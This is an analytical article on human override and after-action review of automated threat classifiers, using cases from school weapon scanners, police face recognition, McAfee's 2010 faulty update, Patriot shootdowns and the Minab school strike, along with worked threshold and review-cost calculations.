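# Human override and after-action review of automated threat classifiers

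## What a threat classifier decides and where people can intervene

A threat classifier is software that scores people, objects, messages or events for possible danger and flags those whose score passes a set level. Schools use threat classifiers to look for guns in camera footage and in students' bags. Police forces use them to pick wanted people out of a crowd, and AI companies use them to find users who may be planning violence. The output is a guess about one case, and whether it protects or harms anyone depends on the response, which may be a bag search, a visit from armed officers, a closed account or no action.

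Because the classifier's guess is often wrong, many organisations use human override, in which a person can overrule a flag before it has consequences. Some also use after-action review, in which people go back to the decisions that turned out badly. Both practices are older than the software, but the software increases the number of guesses. In one city's high schools, it produces thousands of alerts before the first lesson.

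### The path of one alert

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland runs Omnilert's gun-detection software on more than 7,000 school cameras. When the software detects an object that looks like a firearm, it generates an alert, which trained district safety staff then validate or cancel, according to the district's *Staff and Community Update* (2025). Software from a competitor, ZeroEyes, works in much the same way. It labels each object in a video frame (a dog, a person, a possible gun) and forwards images of possible guns to a remote operations centre. Once someone there confirms the gun, an alert goes to the local police. The whole sequence reportedly takes less than five seconds, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. The centre's staff see only the images the software flags, not live video, so they can cancel an alert but cannot notice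 a gun that the software missed.

A threat classifier's label is usually based on a number. Face recognition is the clearest example, and a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains the steps. The software turns a face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of people on a list, and scores how similar they are. The operator sets a threshold, which in some British police systems is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software disregards every score below it. A score above the threshold sends an alert to officers near the camera, who decide what to do.

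Text usually takes more steps to review, because a single message is seldom enough to judge a threat. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the alert, find a breach of the rules, or escalate the case to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI may ban a user who breaks the rules, and the user can appeal the ban. If the investigators see an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. "Threshold" can therefore mean either the score at which software flags a conversation or the much higher standard at which people call the police.

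People can intervene at any stage of such a path. Before any alert, somebody chooses the threshold and decides which doors, cameras or conversations the software covers. After an alert, a reviewer can cancel the action before it begins. Once it has begun, the officer at the scene can look again and call it off, though some harm has already been done by then. For example, London's facial recognition cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. Afterwards, appeals and reviews can restore an account, but they can't undo a detention.

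An override is a person's decision that replaces the classifier's, either by cancelling an alert or by raising one that the software did not. An after-action review is a structured examination of a decision once people know how it turned out. An audit checks many decisions, chosen by a sampling rule, to estimate how often the system errs.

Overriding an alert does not always stop the response to it. In October 2025, Baltimore County's safety staff cancelled an Omnilert alert at Kenwood High School, but the principal still contacted a school police officer. Police drew their weapons on a 16-year-old whose bag of Doritos the software had mistaken for a gun (Parker and Pryce, *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*). After-action reviews are slow and narrow by design. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Maryland Public School Critical Life-Threatening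 Incident After-Action Summary Report* (2025) covers one incident at a Baltimore City school on January 16, 2025. The participants met on January 28, the district filed its report on April 22, and the state published the lessons in June. The lessons deal with matters such as first aid and where staff are posted at dismissal. A review like this can explain one event well, but it cannot provide an error rate.

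### Four outcomes and one threshold

Every case a classifier handles ends in one of four ways. A correct alert flags a real threat. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Student arrested after gun detected at Booker T. Washington High School* reports that a scanner at the Atlanta school flagged a student's backpack and the search turned up a gun. WDRB (2026) reported a similar find at a high school in Louisville. A false alarm flags a harmless case, such as the bag of Doritos. A miss is a real threat that the software did not flag or that a reviewer dismissed. A correct dismissal is a harmless case that the software did not flag or that a reviewer cleared. Nearly all cases are correct dismissals, and they go unreported.

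The software raised a false alarm over the Doritos bag and the safety staff correctly dismissed it, so anyone who counts outcomes has to state whether they are counting before or after the reviewer's decision. The same scheme applies to warnings from people. At Dunbar High School in Baltimore, staff received a report of a weapon on February 2, 2026, and police found a student with a handgun. Sixteen days later, a student at the same school reported seeing someone with a weapon. The school locked down for several hours and a search found no gun, according to 92Q's *Baltimore's Dunbar High School on Lockdown Following Gun Report* (2026).

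Misses have several causes, and lowering the threshold fixes only some of them. In January 2025 a student killed a 16-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville while Omnilert's software was running on the school's cameras. The gun never came into view of a camera running the software, so the software had nothing to score. Education Week (2026) describes two shootings at one Dallas school. In April 2024 a student walked through the metal detectors and later shot a classmate. The school police attributed the failure to human error. A year later another student entered through a locked side door that a classmate had opened, then shot and wounded four people.

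When the software can detect a threat, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, because it keeps every alert the higher threshold gave and adds new ones, some for real threats and some for harmless objects. In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife past scanners made by Evolv, a Massachusetts company, and stabbed a classmate. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought a complaint against Evolv over its advertising in 2024. According to the FTC, school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity after the stabbing, which amounts to lowering the threshold, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the rate had previously been half that.

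British police forces have debated the same trade-off using specific figures. Essex Police set their live face recognition threshold at 55, on a different scale from the 0.6 above. A scientific adviser told them that lowering it to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7% and the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%, and that this was not necessarily worth it. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) does not specify what the 0.23% is a share of. If it is a share of faces scanned, the increase alone is more than double the national limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces.

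A threshold determines how many innocent people an organisation will bother for each threat it finds, and in another case the police chose it. In 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for searches of the national custody-photo database, because tests had shown more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reveals that the council reversed the change a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The fall to 14% does not measure how many useful leads were lost, because there is no figure for how many of the lost matches were correct.

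A school can change what students carry through the scanner as well as the threshold. WMAR's *Weapons detection system eyed by Baltimore City Schools accused of over-promising on abilities* reported that Baltimore City's schools had students take their Chromebooks out of their bags before walking through. This removes a common cause of false alarms without changing the scanner's sensitivity to weapons, but it slows the queue.

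### A million cases

Suppose a hypothetical classifier scores 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are real threats. It flags 90% of the threats and 1% of the harmless cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 correct alerts | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 9,999 false alarms | 989,901 correct dismissals | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are real threats, is 0.01%. Precision, the share of alerts that are real threats, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. A reviewer will find that about 99 of every 100 alerts are harmless, even though the software catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless cases.

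In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of threats flagged and f the share of harmless cases flagged, then

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

When threats are rare, precision is low unless f is also tiny. For half of the alerts in the example to be real, the software could raise only 90 false alarms in the million cases, or about one for every 11,000 harmless cases. If 10,000 of the million cases were threats, the same software would have a precision of about 48%. A vendor's test on a sample with many weapons can therefore show much higher precision than schools will get.

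Now suppose somebody raises the threshold so that the software flags 70% of threats and 0.1% of harmless cases. False alarms drop from 9,999 to about 1,000 and precision rises to 6.5%, but misses rise from 10 to 30. Whether 9,000 fewer false alarms are worth 20 more misses depends on how much harm each false alarm and each miss does, which these figures don't measure.

Two common performance measures, overall accuracy and the "false alarm rate", hide all this. The classifier in the table is right in 99% of cases, but a machine that never flagged anything would be right in 99.99%. "False alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless cases flagged (1% in the table) or the share of alerts that are false (99.1%). The 50% in Utica must be the share of harmless cases flagged, since almost every alert at a school door is false at any setting.

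Precision can be high when the false-positive rate f is small enough. Of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition in 2024–25, 2,067 were correct, and POST gives the false-positive rate as 0.0003%, or three in a million. An alert counted as correct if the face belonged to someone on the watchlist, whether or not that person was dangerous. The alerts led to 962 arrests. These figures don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert.

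### The scanners in Baltimore City

Evolv's scanners are at the entrances of 27 high schools in Baltimore City. In January 2026, school officials told a city council committee that the scanners handle about 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% of them set off an alert, nearly always for a laptop, a can or a drink container. That is about 4,200 alerts a day. The scanners had detected no weapons in the whole of the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one, according to the CBS News report *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools has city leaders concerned*. WCBM's account of the hearing, *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school entrances*, instead ties the entry and alert figures to a pilot and says officials reported no guns, rather than no weapons, which would leave open the possibility that the scanners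 had detected knives.

The zero looks odd compared with the results of an earlier trial. In spring 2023, scanners at six of the city's schools made about 73,000 scans, gave 17,500 alerts and found 10 weapons. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* quotes a school spokesman putting the finds at 1% of alerts, but the district's own counts give 0.06%, or one weapon in 1,750 alerts. One weapon in 7,300 scans is close to the base rate in the illustration, but the precision is about fifteen times worse because the scanners flagged 24% of entries, while the imaginary classifier flagged 1%.

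A pilot of Evolv's scanners in the New York subway had much higher precision, at 9%, with 12 knives found and 118 false alarms in about 3,000 searches. The scanners flagged a smaller share of harmless people than in the Baltimore trial, and knives were about thirty times as common among those searched as weapons had been in Baltimore.

At the rate of the 2023 trial, 14,000 entries a day over a 180-day school year would have produced more than 300 weapons, but the district reported none. Students may have stopped bringing weapons once they knew about the scanners, or they may have brought weapons that the scanners or the staff searching bags missed. It may also be that the ten weapons of 2023 were mostly knives and the later zero refers to guns. The count is consistent with each of these explanations, so it doesn't by itself show that the system is useless.

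The district's chief of staff, Alison Perkins-Cohen, told the committee that the scanners seemed to be acting as a deterrent, and a Utah district with the same equipment reports a strong correlation between the scanners' arrival and a drop in weapons on campus. Deterrence is a reasonable explanation, but a scanner would detect no weapons whether it deterred every armed student or simply did not work. The Utah correlation is weak support for deterrence because it comes from one district with no comparison school, and the weapon counts may depend on the scanners themselves.

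In at least one case, the scanners may have missed a weapon. A handgun was found in February 2026 inside Dunbar High School, which has scanners at its entrances. WCBM's *Student arrested at Dunbar High School after admitting to having a handgun* says the gun was discovered through a report to staff and does not mention a scanner alert. Councilman Mark Conway, who chairs the committee, asked whether the gun had got through the scanners or around them, and the district had not answered when WCBM's *Questions remain after student found with handgun inside Dunbar High School* appeared. In a 2021 field test at an Ohio stadium, scanners missed 42% of knives. Evolv says it has improved the system since, and the testers warn that stadium results do not carry over directly to schools. Estimating how many weapons get past the doors in Baltimore would require a deliberate search for misses.

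The district pays $5.5 million over four years, and on a typical morning its staff must clear thousands of students who are carrying nothing more dangerous than a laptop. If the benefit is deterrence, the district may not need a sophisticated classifier, because a student who expects a search has the same reason to leave a gun at home whatever machine is at the door. Utica replaced its Evolv scanners with ordinary metal detectors, which cost about a tenth as much, according to Conor Healy of IPVM, a research group that studies the surveillance industry.

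## How volume and speed change what is required

A guard who searches bags on suspicion raises no more alerts than one person can check, because the same person does both jobs. In Baltimore City's high schools, scanners raise the alerts, and staff have about 4,200 to clear each morning. Classifiers also differ from people who decide one case at a time because a single software fault can spoil thousands of decisions at once, and the software can start a response before anyone has time to find out that it is wrong.

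### Workload

The classifier in the million-case example raised 10,089 alerts. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each, clearing them takes

10,089 × 3 ÷ 60 ≈ 504 hours,

which is a day's work for 84 people who each review for six hours. They would find 90 real threats, or one for every 5.6 hours of checking.

Whether the software saves work depends on what the organisation did before. Reviewing all million cases for three minutes each would take 50,000 hours, and the software removes 99% of that work. But few organisations were doing it. A school district with 7,000 cameras is unlikely to have paid people to watch them all, so the 504 hours would be new work.

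When people decide one case at a time, the number of suspicions grows only with the number of people looking. With a classifier, connecting another thousand cameras adds alerts in proportion, but the number of reviewers stays the same until someone pays for more, so each alert gets less time. Ten reviewers with six hours each would have 21 seconds for each of the 10,089 alerts, without anyone having decided that 21 seconds was enough. That may be enough time to recognise a laptop in a scanner's image, but it is not enough to read a user's conversations in context. An organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers still catch at that pace.

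Managers can restore the three minutes per check by hiring, covering fewer cases, leaving some alerts unchecked or raising the threshold. The higher threshold in the earlier example produced about 1,070 alerts, which take 53 hours to check, but it missed 20 more threats. Catching those 20 by returning to the lower threshold would take another 451 hours, or more than 22 hours per threat, compared with the average of 5.6. The choice of threshold therefore affects how much staff time must be budgeted, even if different offices set the threshold and the budget.

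A daily total can still mislead, because alerts come in bunches and staff have to keep up with students as they arrive. Baltimore City's 4,200 alerts average about 156 for each of the 27 schools. At three minutes each, checking them would take nearly eight hours of staff time per school. If students arrive over half an hour, a school would need 16 people at the door, or two if each bag took 20 seconds to check.

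Alerts that arrive at random also form queues, even when there are enough reviewers on average. Suppose one reviewer handles them and a check takes three minutes on average, with the wide variation that textbook queueing models assume. The average wait before the reviewer opens an alert is then

wait = 3 minutes × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time opens an alert after an average of 57 minutes. At 80% the wait is 12 minutes, and at 10% it is 20 seconds. A backlog of an hour may be tolerable for a spam filter, but an organisation that wants a person to look at a possible gun within seconds has to pay reviewers who spend most of the day waiting.

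### Mistakes that arrive together

If 1,000 decisions each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and every mistake has its own cause, such as a tired officer or a bad camera angle, there will be about 10 mistakes, give or take 3. If all 1,000 decisions instead depend on one piece of software, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes every one of them wrong, the average is still 10 mistakes, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

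| | Separate causes | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 100 |
| Chance of no mistakes | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of 1,000 mistakes | effectively zero | 1 in 100 |

Most real systems fall somewhere between the two columns. If n is the number of decisions, p the chance of a mistake in each and ρ the correlation between any two mistakes, the standard deviation of the total is

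√( n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ).

In this example, a correlation of only 0.05 raises it from 3 to 22, so even a weak common cause matters when there are many decisions.

A good record is weak evidence against a shared flaw. An organisation whose mistakes are independent sees some every week and learns roughly how often they happen. A shared flaw will probably cause no visible mistakes until the day it causes 1,000, and the organisation has to compensate everyone affected. The flaw is then easy to find, because checking any of those cases will reveal it, and one correction fixes the software for everybody, whereas correcting a bad habit in 1,000 officers takes far longer. But this helps little if all 1,000 decisions have taken effect before anyone checks the first.

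People share errors too when they have had the same training or work from the same list. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 1% of cases, and a reviewer who can override it has independent information and catches nine out of ten of its errors. The error rate falls to 0.1%. If the reviewer consults the same faulty record as the software, the error rate may stay at 1%.

Antivirus software, a threat classifier that blocks files matching descriptions of known malicious programs, provides a well-documented case of a shared flaw. On April 21, 2010, McAfee sent its customers update 5958, which described a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. The description also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run. McAfee's software quarantined the file, and the computer shut down or crashed, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. The false alarm did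 more damage than many viruses do because the software quarantined the file without asking anyone.

The fault appeared only on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. The update had passed McAfee's tests, according to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*. In *McAfee* (2010), a Phys.org news report, a company executive blamed a recent change to the test environment. A blogger at 404 Tech Support (2010), citing a presentation by McAfee's chief executive and one of its engineers, writes that an experienced engineer had altered the environment to match a defence customer's. Nobody restored the standard one, and the altered environment hid the fault. By this account, the test environment no longer resembled the machines on which customers would run the update. The account is second-hand, but it agrees with the company's statement.

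Large organisations used a McAfee tool called ePolicyOrchestrator to distribute updates across their networks. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, the tool spread the faulty file faster, but it could not then deliver McAfee's corrected update or small patch to the affected computers because they had lost their network connections.

Staged release, in which a company sends a change to a small group first and waits for results before widening the group, would have limited the damage. Suppose an update will disable one in five of a million computers. Sent to all of them at once, it disables 200,000. If the company starts with 1,000 and stops when some fail, it disables about 200. The first group has to include the kinds of machine that might fail. When the vulnerable kind makes up one machine in 1,000, a random group of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes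 a group of about 3,000 to bring that chance down to 5%. The company also has to treat missing reports from the first group as a sign of failure because, as in McAfee's case, a computer that has lost its connection cannot report an error.

Staging delays protection. A new virus spreads while most customers wait for the update, and the faster it spreads, the more harm each hour of waiting does. A company can reduce this harm by shortening the stages, or by sending everyone the new description set to report matches but not yet block them. A school district that wants to make its scanners more sensitive can use the same methods. It can change one entrance first and count the alerts before it changes the other 26 schools.

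Fast rollback, the return to the last version that worked, limits the damage from flaws that get through the first stage. The rollback must not depend on anything the classifier can disable, a requirement ePolicyOrchestrator did not meet. A machine could, for instance, store the previous version and return to it after a failed start. It also helps if the classifier's action is reversible. McAfee's software quarantined the Windows file rather than destroying it, so owners could restore it once they had installed the patch. An account suspension is also reversible, but a police stop is not, so a system that sends officers needs a check before the action to guard against a shared flaw.

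### A minute to decide

A reviewer can examine the software's decision before it is acted on only if there is enough time between the alert and the moment when the harm becomes irreversible. In that time, the reviewer has to notice the alert, find information that the software did not have, reach a judgement and get the order through. If there isn't enough time for all of these steps, the reviewer can approve the decision but can't really examine it.

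During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot system had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Patriot tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles at those it identifies as threats. Its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, killing three airmen. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two, which was returning to its base in Kuwait early on March 23, local time. The second was a US Navy F-18 shot down on April 2, flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was alone in the aircraft, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004).

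The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met Patriot's programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

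The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. The British investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained the crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little training in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, since the battery was the apparent target.

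The crew checked for an IFF reply, but this could not expose the error because Patriot's software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado had not replied because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power supply failure, and the cockpit did not display the fault. Two other sources might have corrected the mistake. One was a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded it. The other was battalion headquarters, which had a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. Even a crew that habitually doubted the software would have had little evidence to contradict it.

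The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, placed the two shootdowns in a larger count. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and there were about 60 Patriot units on the ground. By the Board's reckoning the possible observations of friendly aircraft were in the millions, so that even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. The arithmetic is simple:

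expected failures = encounters × chance of failure in each.

Multiplying 41,000 flights by 60 units gives nearly 2.5 million pairings. A failure rate of one in a million would produce two or three shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and there were two. Not every flight came near every unit, so the failure rate per real encounter must have been higher. The Board also counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, all probable or certain successes. Including the two shootdowns, nearly one in five of the eleven engagements was against a friendly aircraft.

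The Board described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and said that a heavy missile attack would require this. But the war involved nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights. For those conditions, the Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also expected future wars to combine heavy missile attacks with crowded skies, in which case no single setting would suit. Human control does not eliminate mistaken attacks, either. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel, as O'Connor recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

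### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials, several of them involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and satellite images from 2018 show painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times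 in later years, but nobody corrected the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often enter its data by hand. The label that marked the school as a military site was therefore an error in records that people kept, and no published account traces it to AI. It was also a shared error, as described above, because everyone who relied on the database, with or without software, started from the same false label.

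Preparations for the war left little time to discover errors. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had drawn up the target lists beforehand and many people worked in parallel, so nobody had to choose a target in 86 seconds. But preparation had also become faster. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with the Maven Smart System, as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports.

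Maven, a platform made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and can suggest targets and help staff rank them. It also takes in document summaries from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. In the sequence that leads to a strike, Maven comes after the intelligence arrives and before people such as lawyers and commanders conduct their reviews. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy still required humans to select every target, but argues that Maven let the process move faster than people could validate its steps.

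Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, whose job was to look for civilians, by about 90%. The team at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, went from ten people to one. A letter from senators to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026) gives the same figures. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site, which officials attributed partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

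A rough calculation shows the effect of the cut. If a specialist needs half an hour to compare a target with recent images and public sources, checking the 1,000 targets on the first day's list would take 500 hours. A team of ten could plausibly have finished before the war, in a little over six working days. One person would have needed more than 12 weeks and could not have finished in time. Half an hour is an assumption, and a serious dispute about a site could take much longer.

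Centcom did vet targets before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times. Under American doctrine, vetting is an optional step in which officials check whether the intelligence is accurate, including by considering new imagery and disagreements about what a site is. But reviewers can consider only the disagreements they receive, and the analyst's 2019 remark was in a separate system. The targeting officials used imagery that was seven years old.

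Verification on this scale is slow. In 2017 American intelligence staff began to refresh several thousand outdated target entries for North Korea, and the critical ones took more than a year. The military could strike 1,000 targets in a day but could not verify that many old entries as quickly, so it had to check them in peacetime or remove unchecked sites from the list.

The target at Minab was a building, so the attackers could choose when to strike, unlike the Patriot crew, who had to decide before an apparently approaching missile arrived. Planners wanted to strike many sites at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That was a reason to hit confirmed military sites on the first day, but it does not explain why they had to include a site whose imagery was seven years old. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything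 feasible to verify a target. Feasibility depends partly on the time available, which the attackers controlled. United Nations investigators later concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target.

### What part AI played

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the compound was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the base was neither. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. An early internal review also pointed to human error, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned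 from the Minab School Strike* (2026).

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later described a larger role for AI, telling the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. The school, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets and was among those it recommended for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

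These accounts agree about where the false label came from but differ over why nobody caught it. The investigation's officials are in a better position to know than Albergotti's sources, who spoke before the full inquiry was finished. But the officials are anonymous, and outsiders cannot yet check their claims against the report. Palantir has a commercial interest in its answer, which may still be correct but incomplete, because software can do everything its contract requires while the people using it skip a check they think it performs.

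The Völkerrechtsblog article argues that human error should not be separated from the software, because a system that processes information quickly also spreads false information quickly unless somebody verifies it independently. That danger seems real, but the argument leaves open how much difference Maven made in Minab. Analysts had left the entry uncorrected for years while under no time pressure, so a slower process might have sent the same site to the same commanders. But when staff spent hours on a list, someone might have opened a recent image in that time. The evidence supports the conclusion that Maven shortened the period in which people could have noticed the error, and that some of them believed it had a safeguard that it lacked, but not that AI identified a school as a naval base.

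An organisation can correct that misunderstanding with little effort. Before relying on such a system, it can write down which checks the software makes and which remain with people, then feed the system a record known to be out of date and see whether a warning appears. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says they have already caught some. Automated checks against public maps could do something similar. Such checks would help people reach a judgement faster, whereas Maven's earlier gains in speed had mainly left them less time to make one.

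The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that an American general credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. It is often sensible for a pilot to act on a warning before anyone has checked it, because a false warning may lead to an unnecessary turn, while a true warning that arrives too late may lead to the pilot's death. A strike on a fixed building is different because delaying it by a day usually does less harm than making a mistake.

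Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the investigation in March and put an Air Force general from outside the command in charge of it. The general's report went to Centcom in April. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26, 2026. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk depends more on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than on whether a person or a machine gave it. Without that check, Lewis said, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

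## Choosing which alerts a person must check before action

Ten reviewers who each work six hours and spend three minutes per alert can check only 1,200 of the 10,089 alerts in the million-case example, so the organisation needs a rule for the rest. A common rule uses two thresholds. The software dismisses every case that scores below the lower threshold and acts by itself on every case above the upper one, and a reviewer decides the cases in between. Some email systems, for example, deliver ordinary messages, delete obvious spam and hold doubtful messages until someone has looked at them.

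### Where more review stops paying

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated this design. They gave each of 10,000 imaginary cases a probability of being positive, meaning that it is the thing the software looks for. They then tried 900 pairs of thresholds and ran each pair 100 times, with a reviewer who never made a mistake. Most of the probabilities lay near 0 or near 1, a pattern they had seen in their own company's software, which decides whether two database records describe the same thing. They scored the results with F1, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1:

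F1 = 2 × correct alerts / (2 × correct alerts + false alarms + misses).

When about half the cases were positive and a person reviewed 20% of them, the best pair of thresholds gave an F1 of about 0.93. More review raised the score by smaller and smaller amounts. The reason is easiest to see when the aim is to get as many cases right as possible. Reviewing a case with a 50% probability of being positive prevents 0.5 errors on average, compared with 0.05 for a case with a 95% probability, so a team that starts with the most doubtful cases prevents fewer errors with each further hour of review.

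The amount of review needed also depends on the software's confidence. Using real scores from the record-matching software, Muric and Minton calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases going to a person. But they had no correct answers to compare with, so they assumed the software's probabilities were accurate. Under that assumption, software that gave wrong answers with high confidence would have produced an equally good figure.

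For threat classifiers, the simulation is useful mainly as a guide to the shape of the curve. Even in its most lopsided version, about a third of the cases were positive, compared with one in 10,000 in the million-case example, and F1 counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Muric and Minton also don't name a point at which to stop reviewing. The curve flattens gradually, so that point depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm the errors do. They leave that version of the problem to others, though solving it takes only a little algebra.

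### Thresholds from costs

Let p be the probability that a case is a real threat. A review costs r, acting on a harmless case costs F, and leaving a real threat alone costs M. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs of the three choices are

dismiss: p × M

act automatically: (1 − p) × F

review: r.

Review is cheaper than dismissal when p × M is more than r, and cheaper than automatic action when (1 − p) × F is more than r. A person should therefore see the case when

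r / M < p < 1 − r / F.

With r = 5, F = 500 and M = 100,000, the band runs from 0.005% to 99%. Because r is so small compared with F and M, a perfect reviewer should check almost every alert with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a threat.

If there is too little time to review every case, the same costs can be used to decide which to take first. Review is most valuable when dismissing and acting have the same expected cost, which happens at p = F / (F + M), or about 0.5%. Checking such a case saves about 492. Checking a case at 50% saves only 245, even though it looks far more doubtful, because the software could act on it without review at an expected cost of 250.

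Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they pass a share a of false alarms and cancel a share m of real threats. A review now costs

r + p × m × M + (1 − p) × a × F.

At the lower threshold this equals the cost of dismissal, p × M. Collecting the terms in p gives

r + aF = p × ((1 − m)M + aF),

lower threshold = (r + aF) / ((1 − m)M + aF).

At the upper threshold it equals the cost of automatic action, (1 − p) × F, which gives

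upper threshold = ((1 − a)F − r) / (mM + (1 − a)F).

If the reviewer approves action on 20% of false alarms and cancels it for 10% of real threats, the lower threshold is 105 / 90,100, or about 0.12%, and the upper one is 395 / 10,400, or about 3.8%. The review band shrinks from nearly the whole scale to a narrow range near the bottom. Most of the drop in the upper threshold comes from cancelled responses to real threats. For a case with a 10% chance of being a real threat, automatic action has an expected cost of 450. Review has an expected cost of 1,095, of which 1,000 comes from the chance that the reviewer cancels action on a real threat.

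A fallible reviewer can still be well worth paying. The alerts in the million-case example have an average probability of 0.9%, which lies inside the band. Dismissing all 10,089 of them would cost 9 million, and acting on all of them would cost 5 million. Sending them to the fallible reviewer would cost just under 2 million, and a perfect reviewer would reduce that to about 50,000.

An upper threshold of 3.8% should worry anyone who might be flagged, since about 96 of every 100 people at that score are harmless. The threshold is this low because a miss is treated as 200 times as bad as a false alarm. A false-alarm cost (F) of 500 might be reasonable for a bag search, but it is too low for a response in which police draw their weapons on a teenager. The table therefore raises F and keeps r and M the same.

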